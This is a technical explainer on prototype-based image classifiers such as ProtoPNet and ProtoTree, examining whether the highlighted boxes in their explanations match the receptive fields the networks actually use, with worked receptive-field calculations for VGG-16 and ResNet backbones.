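# Receptive fields and prototype explanations: does the highlighted region match what the network uses?

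## What is a prototype explanation, and how is its highlighted region drawn?

A prototype explanation uses examples to explain an image classifier's decision. The user sees the new photograph with a box around one part (the *highlighted region*), a piece of a training photograph that this part resembles, and a number for how much the resemblance contributed to the decision. For a picture of a small brown bird, one line of the explanation might pair a box around the head with the head of a clay-colored sparrow from the training set. The training piece represents a *prototype*, a vector (list of numbers) that the classifier learned in training and compares with every new image.

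The first widely known classifier of this kind was ProtoPNet, short for Prototypical Part Network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built it to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs. They contrasted it with post hoc methods, which fit an explanation to a network that has already been trained. ProtoPNet uses its comparisons with prototypes to choose a class, so an explanation that lists those comparisons lists something the network did. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives this as one reason researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, mention later prototype models for inspecting power grids, for chest X-rays and for finding Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans.

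What ProtoPNet compares, however, is vectors, and what the user sees is pixels. Getting from one to the other takes a separate procedure.

### From pixels to a grid of vectors

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network. In a convolution, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel under the kernel by the weight over it and adds up the products to get one number of the output. A kernel 2 pixels wide fits into an image 3 pixels wide in two positions, so the output is 2 wide. In general, a kernel of width k turns an input of width n into an output of width n − k + 1. This shrinkage adds up over many layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a 240 by 240 image that shrinks to 200 by 200 after ten layers of 5 by 5 kernels, losing 30% of its area from the margins. *Padding* prevents this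 by adding a border, usually of zeros, around the input before the kernel passes over it.

*Stride* is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, count the output size as the number of steps the kernel makes, plus one for its starting position. For an input of width n, a kernel of width k, padding p on each side and stride s, the output width is (n + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 3 by 3 kernel with padding 1 and stride 2 turns a width of 224 into 112. Some networks instead shrink the input with pooling layers, which slide a window in the same way but keep only the largest value inside it.

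Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, and a kernel spans all three. Each layer applies many kernels, so every position in its output holds a vector with one entry per kernel. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero, because otherwise the stacked weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The network halves the width five times, from 224 to 7, while the vectors grow longer.

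The network that does all this is the *backbone*. Designers usually start with one already trained on a large set of ordinary photographs. Its output is the *feature map*, here a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the vector in each cell is a *patch embedding*. Chen and colleagues used the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard network, and added two layers of 1 by 1 kernels, which recombine the numbers within a cell without using neighbouring cells. This turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patch embeddings of 512 numbers each.

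Neighbouring cells of this map lie 32 pixels apart in the image, since 224 divided by 7 is 32. The grid divides the image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, but each patch embedding can depend on far more of the image than its own square. Using the cell spacing as the patch size is a convention. In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, a later prototype network, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) reduced the strides of two layers so that the same kind of backbone gave a map of 28 by 28 cells, only 8 pixels apart. They still showed users squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which now overlapped.

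### From vectors to a class score

ProtoPNet holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length as a patch embedding. For every prototype p and every patch embedding z the network computes the squared distance d², which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, and converts it into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the fraction finite when the two vectors are identical. (The 2018 preprint has the formula as log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), which differs only by an ε in the numerator.) With ε at 0.0001, identical vectors score 9.2. The score falls to 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.69 at 1, and 0.10 at 10. It is therefore large only when the vectors are nearly identical, and beyond a certain distance it hardly changes as they move further apart.

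The 49 scores for one prototype form its *similarity map*. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score in each map, which reduces the 98,000 comparisons for one image to 2,000 scores, one for each prototype and the cell that matches it best. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 1.993 on a prototype from the head of that species and 0.697 on one from the head of a field sparrow. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of about 0.16 and 0.99.

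The last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adds up the products for each class. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Lincoln sparrow, classified by a version of the network trained on larger, cropped pictures. The prototype that matches best comes from the wing and body of a Lincoln sparrow. It scores 3.758 and has a weight of about 1.05, so it contributes 3.938 points. A head prototype scores only 2.282 but has a higher weight, about 1.36, so it contributes 3.101. All the contributions add up to 22.749 points for "Lincoln sparrow" and 14.891 for "Henslow sparrow". These totals are the exact numbers the network uses to pick its answer.

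Training has three stages. The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together and keeps the last layer fixed. In that layer, each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. The training loss adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One pulls at least one patch embedding of each training image towards some prototype of the right species, and the other pushes the patch embeddings away from prototypes of the wrong species.

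The next stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of its own species. Before projection, a prototype is a free vector that need not correspond to anything in any photograph. Afterwards, it is the embedding of one cell of a known photograph, so the explanation can show a picture of it. Two prototypes may be projected onto the same cell. This happened with the common tern, where two identical prototypes, each of weight 1.323, can be counted as one of weight 2.646. Other prototypes were projected onto the background, such as the greenery in a photograph of a ruby-throated hummingbird.

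Finally, the last layer is trained alone, with a penalty that pushes its negative weights towards zero. The penalty is meant to keep the network from classifying by elimination, as in "this is species A because it does not resemble species B".

### From the similarity map to a box

The steps above don't require a picture. To make one, ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image, producing the *upsampling map*, then keeps the highest values and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The enlargement uses bicubic interpolation, which computes each pixel's value as a blend of the 16 nearest cells, with weights that depend only on distance. The result is a smooth heat map with 50,176 values, all computed from the same 49 scores. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that this artificial resolution leads non-experts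 to believe that each pixel's importance has been estimated.

Suppose the best match is in the third row and fifth column of the 7 by 7 map. The centre of that cell is 144 pixels from the left edge of the image and 80 from the top, and the heat map peaks near there. The top 5% of the image's 50,176 pixels is about 2,500 pixels, which would fill a 50 by 50 square. If the scores fall off evenly on all sides, the region is closer to a disc, and the box around it measures about 57 by 57. With either shape, the highlighted region has about two and a half times the area of the best-matching cell, which is 32 by 32 pixels.

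The box can also come out much larger. If a second cell, in the sixth row and second column, scores almost as high, the top 5% splits into two patches, each about 40 pixels across, and the smallest box around both is about 136 pixels on a side. That box covers more than a third of the image, and most of what lies inside it did not closely match the prototype. The class score hardly changes, because it depends only on the higher-scoring of the two cells. Carmichael and colleagues mention such near-ties as one way the box can be badly wrong even under the method's own assumptions.

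ProtoPNet cuts at the 95th percentile, according to the version of the paper that Chen and colleagues published at a conference in 2019. The 2018 preprint describes the enlargement but gives no figure. Other published accounts disagree about the cut-off. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, also report the 95th percentile, and Carmichael and colleagues likewise describe a box around the largest 5% of values. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, give the 90th percentile instead. A test that cuts at the 90th percentile examines about 5,000 pixels, equivalent to a 71 by 71 square, which is twice the area kept at the 95th.

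ProtoPNet uses the same procedure to select the piece of the training photograph. It runs the photograph that supplied the prototype through the backbone, computes the similarity map, in which the source cell now matches perfectly, and enlarges the map as before. The picture of the prototype therefore depends on the drawing procedure as much as the box on the new image does. Projection guarantees which cell the prototype came from, but not which pixels.

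### ProtoTree's variant

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the long weighted sum with a decision tree, ProtoTree. Each fork of the tree holds one prototype. The network finds the patch embedding closest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the image right with weight exp(−d) and left with weight 1 − exp(−d). The weight going right is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.37 at a distance of 1. The prediction is the average of the class probabilities stored at the leaves, weighted by the share of the total weight that reaches each leaf. The absence of a part can therefore count as evidence as much as its presence.

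A ProtoTree gives shorter explanations than ProtoPNet. On CUB it needed about 202 prototypes, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet, and following a single path, on average eight forks long, almost always gave the same answer as using the whole tree. Its accuracy in 2020 was 82.2%, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, though the two figures come from different backbones. Projection, which replaces each prototype with a real patch embedding, changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points because the prototypes were already very close to those embeddings after training.

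ProtoTree also draws its region differently. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, it sets every cell of the similarity map except the best one to zero before enlarging the map. A second-best match elsewhere in the image therefore can't stretch the box, as it did in the two-peak example. In this respect the drawing matches the computation, because the fork also uses only the best cell. Nauta and colleagues later called it a design choice whether to show one cell or all similar ones, and they are right as far as the prediction goes, since it is the same either way.

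(The literature is careless about the formulas as well. Sacha and colleagues write ProtoPNet's similarity with the plain distance where the original squares it, and Xu-Darme and colleagues write ProtoTree's with the squared distance where the original does not. The order of the cells is the same in each case, so the same cell wins, but the scores differ and with them the shape of ProtoPNet's heat map.)

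### What the picture claims

Each line of a prototype explanation contains three claims: the prototype added a given number of points to the class score, a given cell of the feature map matched it best, and the highlighted pixels are what matched.

The points and the cell come directly from the computation. The points are a score times a weight, and they sum exactly to the class total. The cell is the one with the highest score in the similarity map. Either could be wrong only if the code that prints the explanation had a bug. The same is true in ProtoTree of which prototype decided a fork and which cell it matched.

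The classification never uses the box, so one can change how the box is drawn without changing any prediction. Schlinge and colleagues treat the drawing as a separate component of the model and replace the usual procedure with one that traces the similarity score back through the backbone's layers. Carmichael and colleagues imagine a backbone that ends by transposing its feature map, exchanging rows and columns. Because ProtoPNet takes the maximum over all cells regardless of their position, every score and prediction would stay the same, but the box would move to the other side of the image's diagonal. The box's position therefore depends on an assumption about the backbone, that each cell represents the pixels under it when the grid is stretched over the image.

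They add that the original paper doesn't justify this assumption. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues come closest when they say that the similarity map preserves the spatial layout of the feature map, and can therefore be enlarged to show which part of the image is most similar to the prototype. The similarity map does preserve that layout, but this doesn't justify the earlier, doubtful step from the image to the feature map.

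The assumption has some basis. Real backbones do not transpose their output, and a kernel takes its input from around its own position, so a cell near the top left does depend partly on the top left of the image. The backbone's architecture and weights determine how much the cell depends on the rest of the image, and the upsampling map contains no information about either. Xu-Darme and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's code computes how far each cell's receptive field extends but never uses the result. Sacha and colleagues observe that users tend to assume the box shows everything the cell depends on.

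Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reasoned. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They were writing about language models, where the distinction is still used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests whose results may differ.

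A prototype network's explanation can be faithful about how the network reaches its decision but unfaithful about which pixels it uses. Nauta and colleagues call the drawn ProtoTree "a faithful model explanation" because the patch embedding they visualise is the one the tree uses to route the image. This shows that the explanation identifies the correct route and feature-map cell, but not that the highlighted rectangle matches the pixels the tree used.

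In one example from Nauta and colleagues, a fork in a ProtoTree separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern, and the picture of its prototype shows a green leaf. They interpret this as a learned bias that the picture reveals, since the terns in the training photographs mostly have sky or water behind them. They may well be right, but the patch embedding may also depend on the bird next to the leaf, in which case the tree is less biased than it appears. The picture alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

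## Which pixels can one patch embedding depend on?

The backbone's architecture partly determines whether the bird could have influenced the match on the green leaf. A pixel can affect a patch embedding only if a chain of kernels connects the two. Without such a chain, changing the pixel's colour leaves the embedding unchanged, whatever weights the network has learned. The connected pixels make up the embedding's *theoretical receptive field*.

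For most convolutional networks, the field depends only on the kernel widths, strides and paddings, so one can calculate it before training. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call it the "effective receptive field", but that term now usually means the smaller set of pixels with an appreciable influence.

### How the field grows from layer to layer

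Along a single row of pixels, each cell in the first layer's output depends on 3 pixels if the kernel is 3 wide. A kernel of the same width in the second layer covers three neighbouring cells. Their fields overlap, so the new cell depends on 5 pixels rather than 9. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the three cells lie 2 pixels apart instead of 1, and the new cell depends on 7 pixels.

In general, a kernel of width k covers k neighbouring cells of the layer below, and it takes k − 1 steps to get from the first of them to the last. Each step, measured in image pixels, equals the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Adding the layer therefore widens the field by k − 1 times that product. Starting from a single pixel and adding up over all layers gives the width r:

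r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1))

Here k_l is the kernel width of layer l and s_l is its stride. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive this formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* and treat a pooling layer as a kernel as wide as its window. Operations on a single cell, such as setting negative values to zero, count as kernels of width 1 and do not widen the field, and neither do ProtoPNet's two extra layers of 1 by 1 kernels. A layer's stride multiplies the contribution of every layer after it but does not widen that layer's own field.

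One can also compute the width backwards from the output. A layer with kernel width k and stride s computes r neighbouring cells from (r − 1)s + k neighbouring cells of its input. Le and Borji apply both the forward and backward methods to part of a network that estimates people's poses, and get a width of 400 pixels each time. The forward method gives the width for every layer in one pass, while the backward method must be repeated for each layer of interest.

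### A worked example: VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups. All of them use 3 by 3 kernels with stride 1 and padding 1. Each group ends with a 2 by 2 pooling layer with stride 2. Each convolutional layer therefore widens the receptive field by twice the current distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring cells, and each pooling layer widens it by that distance once.

| Group | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Number of 3 by 3 layers | Width they add | Width added by pooling | Total width |
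|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 96 | 16 | 212 |

A cell after the fifth pooling layer therefore has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. More than half of that width comes from the last group of layers, where neighbouring cells are already 16 pixels apart.

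Padding does not change the width of the receptive field, but it affects where the field lies. A layer with padding p places its first kernel p cells before the edge of its input, which moves the start of the field back by p times the product of the earlier strides, in image pixels. For VGG-16, these shifts add up to 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 3 × 16 = 90 pixels. If the image's pixels run from 0 to 223, the first cell's field starts at −90, outside the image. Each following cell's field starts 32 pixels after the previous one, because 32 is the product of the five pooling strides.

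| Cell along one axis | Field starts at | Field ends at | Pixels inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −90 | 121 | 122 |
| 2 | −58 | 153 | 154 |
| 3 | −26 | 185 | 186 |
| 4 | 6 | 217 | 212 |
| 5 | 38 | 249 | 186 |
| 6 | 70 | 281 | 154 |
| 7 | 102 | 313 | 122 |

The part of a field that extends past the image edge contains only padding, so only the last column matters. Its average is 162.3 pixels. The calculation is the same for rows and columns, so the average area over all 49 cells is 162.3 squared, or about 26,300 pixels, which is 52.5% of the image's 50,176 pixels.

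Carmichael and colleagues call this share the *mean receptive field* and also report 52.5% for VGG-16. They computed it with a program that traces every cell separately, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic. The formula also reproduces their figures for two related networks, 33.5% for VGG-13 and 70.4% for VGG-19.

One square of the 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image. So a VGG-16 patch embedding can depend, on average, on about 26 times as many pixels as the square it nominally represents.

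Cells differ widely from this average. A corner cell can depend on 30% of the image and the central cell on 90%. The fields overlap so much that a block of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of the photograph lies inside all 49 of them. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, so even a cell whose own square contains only foliage can often depend on some of the bird's pixels.

In the earlier example, the best match was in the third row and fifth column, and the box around it was about 57 pixels on a side. That cell's receptive field covers 186 by 186 pixels, which is 69% of the image and more than ten times the area of the box. Only the pixels in the bottom 38 rows and the leftmost 38 columns cannot affect the cell's embedding.

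The mean receptive field, as a percentage of the image, also depends on the image's size. If VGG-16 receives images of 448 by 448 pixels, its field is still 212 pixels wide, but the mean falls to about 17%. This improves precision if the photographs themselves are enlarged, because the bird's head then takes up four times as many pixels and the field covers less of the bird.

### Why most backbones reach the whole image

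ResNet-34, another backbone used with prototypes, is deeper than VGG-16, with 33 convolutional layers before its feature map. After the first layer, the layers come in pairs, and a shortcut adds each pair's input to its output. Some paths from the image to a cell therefore skip most of the kernels. The receptive field is as wide as the widest path, which takes no shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't affect the formula.

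The first layer of ResNet-34 has a 7 by 7 kernel and a stride of 2, so its receptive field is 7 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 pooling layer, also with stride 2, widens the field to 11 pixels. The remaining 32 convolutional layers have 3 by 3 kernels and form four stages of 6, 8, 12 and 6 layers. The field is 59, 179, 547 and 899 pixels wide at the ends of these stages.

The padding adds up to 449 pixels. The first cell's field runs from −449 to 449 and the seventh cell's from −257 to 641, so both contain pixels 0 to 223. Each of the 49 patch embeddings can therefore depend on every pixel, and the mean receptive field is 100% of the image. It would still be 100% on a 448 by 448 pixel image.

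With padding like that of ResNet-34, the receptive field has to be 447 pixels wide, about twice the width of the image, before the corner cells cover the whole image, because about half the width of a corner cell's field lies outside it. Modern backbones easily exceed this. Araujo and colleagues list 1,027 pixels for ResNet-101, 1,507 for ResNet-152 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet. The formula gives 2,071 for DenseNet-121, one of ProtoPNet's backbones.

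In some networks, the receptive field falls just short of covering the whole image, depending on details of the code. Araujo and colleagues give a width of 483 pixels for a TensorFlow version of ResNet-50. The PyTorch version halves the grid one 3 by 3 layer later at three points, which reduces the width to 427 pixels. Cells in the top row therefore miss the image's last ten rows of pixels, and cells in the leftmost column miss its last ten columns. On average, a cell's receptive field still covers 98.7% of the image, so the shortfall makes no practical difference.

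Araujo and colleagues compared well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field's width. MobileNet's field, at 315 pixels, is wider than VGG-16's, and MobileNet comes close to VGG-16's accuracy with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that a large field is necessary for recognising objects, though not sufficient. Their comparison can't establish this, since the networks also differ in depth, in the number of kernels per layer and in their shortcuts. But a backbone chosen for its accuracy will usually have a very wide field.

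Carmichael and colleagues report a mean receptive field of 100% of the image for most backbones of earlier prototype networks. They give VGG-19 as the lowest, at about 70%, but overlook the VGG-16 that Chen and colleagues used, which has a smaller receptive field. They also list ProtoPNet with VGG-19 at 100% in their results on car photographs. This looks like a mistake, because ProtoPNet's additional layers do not widen the receptive field and the same table lists 70.4% for their own model with VGG-19. Neither error affects the main finding, since even the lowest correct figure is more than half the image.

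A theoretical receptive field of 100% means that the architecture lets every pixel affect the embedding, but some pixels may have very little effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the pixels with an appreciable influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. Carmichael and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that existing prototype networks, in most cases, localise to the full image and not to parts of objects. They also ask whether it is fair to present 5% of the image as the part that mattered when the embedding is a function of all of it. Justifying the highlighted box requires evidence beyond the architecture, such as a measurement of the trained network.

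### A shift of half a cell

In VGG-16, the first cell's receptive field runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121, so its centre is at 15.5. The upsampling map puts that cell's score in the first 32-pixel square, which has the same centre but covers much less of the image than the field does.

In ResNet-34, the centres of the receptive fields don't match the positions where the upsampling map puts the scores. Araujo and colleagues point out that when every layer has odd kernels and a padding of half the kernel width, rounded down, the centres start at the first pixel. ResNet-34 has such padding throughout, so the centres are at 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. The upsampling map puts the scores at 15.5, 47.5 and so on, so the heat map's peak is about 16 pixels too far down and to the right, more than a quarter of the width of a 57-pixel box.

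An error of 16 pixels is small relative to a field that covers the whole image, but it matters more if most of the influence comes from near the centre of the field. A box around a bird's eye could then belong on its crown. The error is easy to correct, since the centre of each field can be calculated from the strides and paddings.

### Computing the field for any network

For a network without branches, the formula requires only a list of layers. Araujo and colleagues published a program that also handles branches. It works back from the output to the image, keeping the widest path it has found to each layer. It also checks that all paths are *aligned*, meaning that they have the same total stride and their receptive fields have the same centre.

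If the paths are not aligned, the number of pixels an output cell depends on varies from cell to cell. In an example based on theirs, the network adds the outputs of two paths. Path A has a kernel 5 wide with stride 2 and padding 2, and path B has two successive kernels 3 wide, each with stride 1 and no padding. For the second output cell, path A uses pixels 0 to 4 and path B uses pixels 1 to 5, so the cell depends on six pixels. For the third output cell, both paths use pixels 2 to 6, so it depends on only five.

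Carmichael and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the formula. Their algorithm, FunctionalRF, records the receptive field of each cell in each layer separately. It starts at the image, where the field of each pixel is the pixel itself in all three colours. It then goes through the layers in the order the network computes them and gives each cell the combined fields of all the cells that feed into it. For example, with a 5 by 5 kernel on the image, one cell gets rows 1 to 5 and columns 1 to 5, and the next cell along gets columns 2 to 6.

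To save memory, FunctionalRF stores these fields as ranges of rows and columns. It merges two ranges if they fit together into one block and otherwise keeps both, so the result can have gaps, which a single width cannot express. Gaps arise when a layer's stride is larger than its kernel. For example, a kernel of width 1 with stride 3 reads one cell and skips the next two. The stride-2 shortcuts in ResNet-34 also skip cells, but the 3 by 3 kernels on the parallel path fill the gaps. FunctionalRF needs no assumption about alignment, and it gives the exact field for cells near the edges, where the formula's width includes padding.

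A cruder approach is to change a single input pixel, run the backbone again and note which patch embeddings change. Repeating this for every pixel gives the receptive field of every patch embedding, without requiring any knowledge of how the network is built. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) map their prototypes to the input with a brute-force "ping" method from a 2022 study by Barnes and colleagues.

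Brute force is practical for Narayanan and Bergen because their images are small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 runs of the backbone, one per pixel, though each run tests all cells at once. They classify weather patterns on maps of the tropics with only about 2,000 grid points, and test their method on artificial images of 56 by 56 pixels made up of handwritten digits. Their backbones are also shallow, with three or four rounds of convolution and pooling. To show a prototype, they display its receptive field instead of an enlarged similarity map, so the user sees the region that the prototype vector came from. In the artificial images, this region is small enough to single out one digit.

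However, changing pixels one at a time can miss part of the theoretical field. A pooling layer that keeps only the largest value in its window hides small changes to the other values. The step that sets negative values to zero can also hide a change, and an effect that passes through dozens of layers may become too small for the computer to register. A pixel may therefore be in the field even if changing it has no measurable effect on the embedding of one photograph, though any pixel that does change the embedding is certainly in the field. Testing several photographs and making larger changes reduces the chance of missing pixels.

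### Layers that reach everywhere at once

The formula assumes that each layer computes a cell only from nearby cells. Accordingly, the documentation of torch_ecg, a library for analysing heart signals, limits its receptive-field function to convolutions and non-global pooling. It also warns that positions at the edges have different receptive fields.

The same receptive field calculation works for many variations on the ordinary convolution. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between its weights, so its kernel width k is replaced by α(k − 1) + 1, where α is the spacing. For example, a 3-wide kernel with a spacing of 2 counts as 5 wide. Depthwise convolutions, which process each entry of the vectors separately to save computation, have the same receptive field as ordinary ones with the same kernel.

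Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which several efficient backbones contain, make each cell of the feature map depend on every pixel that feeds into the map. Such a block averages each entry of the vectors over all positions in the map. A small network turns these averages into one multiplier per entry, and the block then multiplies the vector in every cell by them. Inserting one such block after the first pooling layer of VGG-16 would increase the mean receptive field from 52.5% to 100%, but a program that counts only kernels and strides would still report a width of 212 pixels.

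Batch normalisation rescales each entry of the vectors by its mean and spread. During training, it computes these statistics from all positions, and Araujo and colleagues note that the receptive field is then the whole image. After training, the network uses fixed statistics, so the layer does not affect the field when someone asks for an explanation.

Nauta and colleagues reduced the strides in PIP-Net to get a finer grid, which also makes the receptive field smaller. If the last two stages of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 have a stride of 1 instead of 2, the field shrinks from 427 to 235 pixels. The average share of the image it covers falls to about 60%, but a 32-pixel square drawn on the image still covers only 2%. Shrinking the field to the size of a bird's head also requires removing layers or using smaller kernels, as some later prototype networks do.

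## How much does each pixel in the receptive field count?

Pixels in a theoretical receptive field do not all count equally. The *effective receptive field* is the part that has an appreciable influence, though Le and Borji use the term for the whole theoretical field.

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence with a gradient. They take one number y in the middle of the output and compute the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, which is how much y changes per unit of change in a pixel x when that change is very small. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this derivative for all pixels in a single pass. It starts with a gradient of 1 at the chosen output and 0 at all the others, then carries it back to the image. The derivatives depend on the weights and usually on the photograph too, so most of their results are averages over many inputs.

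### Why the influence is bell-shaped

Suppose a stack of layers with kernels 3 wide, stride 1 and equal weights is applied to a single row of pixels. A pixel affects the output through every chain of kernels that connects the two. With equal weights, each chain contributes the same amount, so a pixel's effect is proportional to its number of chains. With one layer, the three pixels in the field have one chain each. With two layers, the five pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 chains, and with three layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. Each new layer replaces every count with the sum of itself and its two neighbours, so adding layers is the same as averaging repeatedly, apart from a constant factor.

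A chain is also a walk from the output down to the image. At each layer it moves one pixel left, stays where it is or moves one pixel right. The share of chains that end at a given pixel is the probability that n random steps add up to that distance, and the sum of many independent steps approaches a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. The variances of the steps add up. A kernel of width k contributes (k² − 1)/12, so after n layers the standard deviation is

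σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For kernels 3 wide, each layer adds 2/3 to the variance of the bell curve. Over n layers, the width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to n but the width of the curve grows only in proportion to √n, so the curve fills a smaller share of the field as the network gets deeper.

| Layers | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) | Width of a box reaching two standard deviations each way | Share of the theoretical field's area in that box |
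|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 3.65 | 14.6 | 12.7% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.30 | 29.2 | 3.3% |

In two dimensions, the influence is the product of one bell curve along the rows and another along the columns. A box extending one standard deviation from the center in each direction covers 68% of each curve, or about 47% of the total influence, and a box extending two covers about 91%. The edges of the field contribute almost nothing. With 20 layers, the central pixel of a row has about 11% of all the chains, while the outermost pixel has only one in 3.5 billion.

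### Random weights, strides and training

Real kernels don't have equal weights. In an untrained network, the weights are random with a mean of zero, so the expected gradient at every pixel is zero. Luo and colleagues therefore study the gradient's variance, and show that it spreads from layer to layer by the same repeated summing. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of this variance. The square root of a bell curve is another bell curve, 1.4 times as wide, so the width for the 20 layers above is about 5.2 pixels.

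The step that sets negative values to zero passes the gradient only where a value was positive. If positive and negative values are equally likely, and independent of the weights, this multiplies the gradient's variance by a constant and doesn't change the shape of the profile. Luo and colleagues give the constant as 1/4, but it should be 1/2. In their simulations, the profile was slightly less regular with this step, partly because the central output is often zero, in which case every pixel's gradient is zero.

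The simulations also confirmed the growth rate. On logarithmic axes, the width of the effective field rose with depth at a slope of 0.56 (the theory predicts 0.5), and its ratio to the theoretical width fell at a slope of −0.43 (the theory predicts −0.5). A pixel counted as inside the field if its value exceeded 4.55% of the value at the centre. The paper describes this cutoff as two standard deviations, but a bell curve falls to that level at about 2.5.

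Giving three layers of a 15-layer network a stride of 2 widened its effective field considerably, as did dilating three layers by factors of 2, 4 and 8. After a stride of 2, each step of the walk covers twice as many image pixels, so each later layer contributes four times the variance. If we treat VGG-16's kernels as uniform and its pooling layers as averages, the variances add up to 764, with three quarters coming from the last group of layers. This gives a standard deviation σ of 27.6 pixels in a theoretical field 212 pixels wide. The 57 by 57 pixel box from the earlier example extends just over one standard deviation from its center in each direction, so it would contain about half of the influence. With random weights, the typical gradient spreads 1.4 times as far, so the box would contain a little under 30%.

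Training changes the profile again. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 17 residual blocks (pairs of layers with a shortcut) on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide. The effective field grew during training but still did not fill the image. A second network, trained to label every pixel of street scenes, had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to about 150 afterwards, or 7% of the theoretical field's area. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) reports a similar pattern for neural processes, models that predict a whole function from a few of its points. Before training, the architecture determines the reach regardless of the data, and in some of the models training then adapts it to the task.

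### Measurements on modern networks

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) made the measurements closest to the setting of prototype networks. They ran backbones pretrained on ImageNet on the bird photographs of CUB, at 224 by 224 pixels. For each photograph, they averaged the entries of the feature vector at the central cell of the 7 by 7 feature map and computed the gradient of that average. They dropped the negative gradient values so that they would not cancel the positive ones, then averaged over the photographs and fitted a bell curve. The table compares their widths with those the formula gives for uniform kernels, ignoring shortcuts.

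| Backbone | Theoretical width (pixels) | σ calculated for uniform kernels | σ measured in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 54 | 75 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 77 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 51 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 74 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 89 | 60 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the calculated width increases by three quarters, but the measured width does not increase. Kim and colleagues point out that this contradicts the prediction that the width grows with the square root of depth. Shortcuts are a likely reason. Luo and colleagues had already concluded that shortcuts make the effective field smaller. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which very deep residual networks behave like collections of shallow ones. If so, most of the influence travels along paths that skip most of the kernels.

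The bell curve is also only an approximation. It fits ResNet-50 well (R² of 0.95) and ResNet-34 less well (0.79). Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels within the curve, which arises because a kernel of odd width with a stride of 2 covers some pixels more often than their neighbours.

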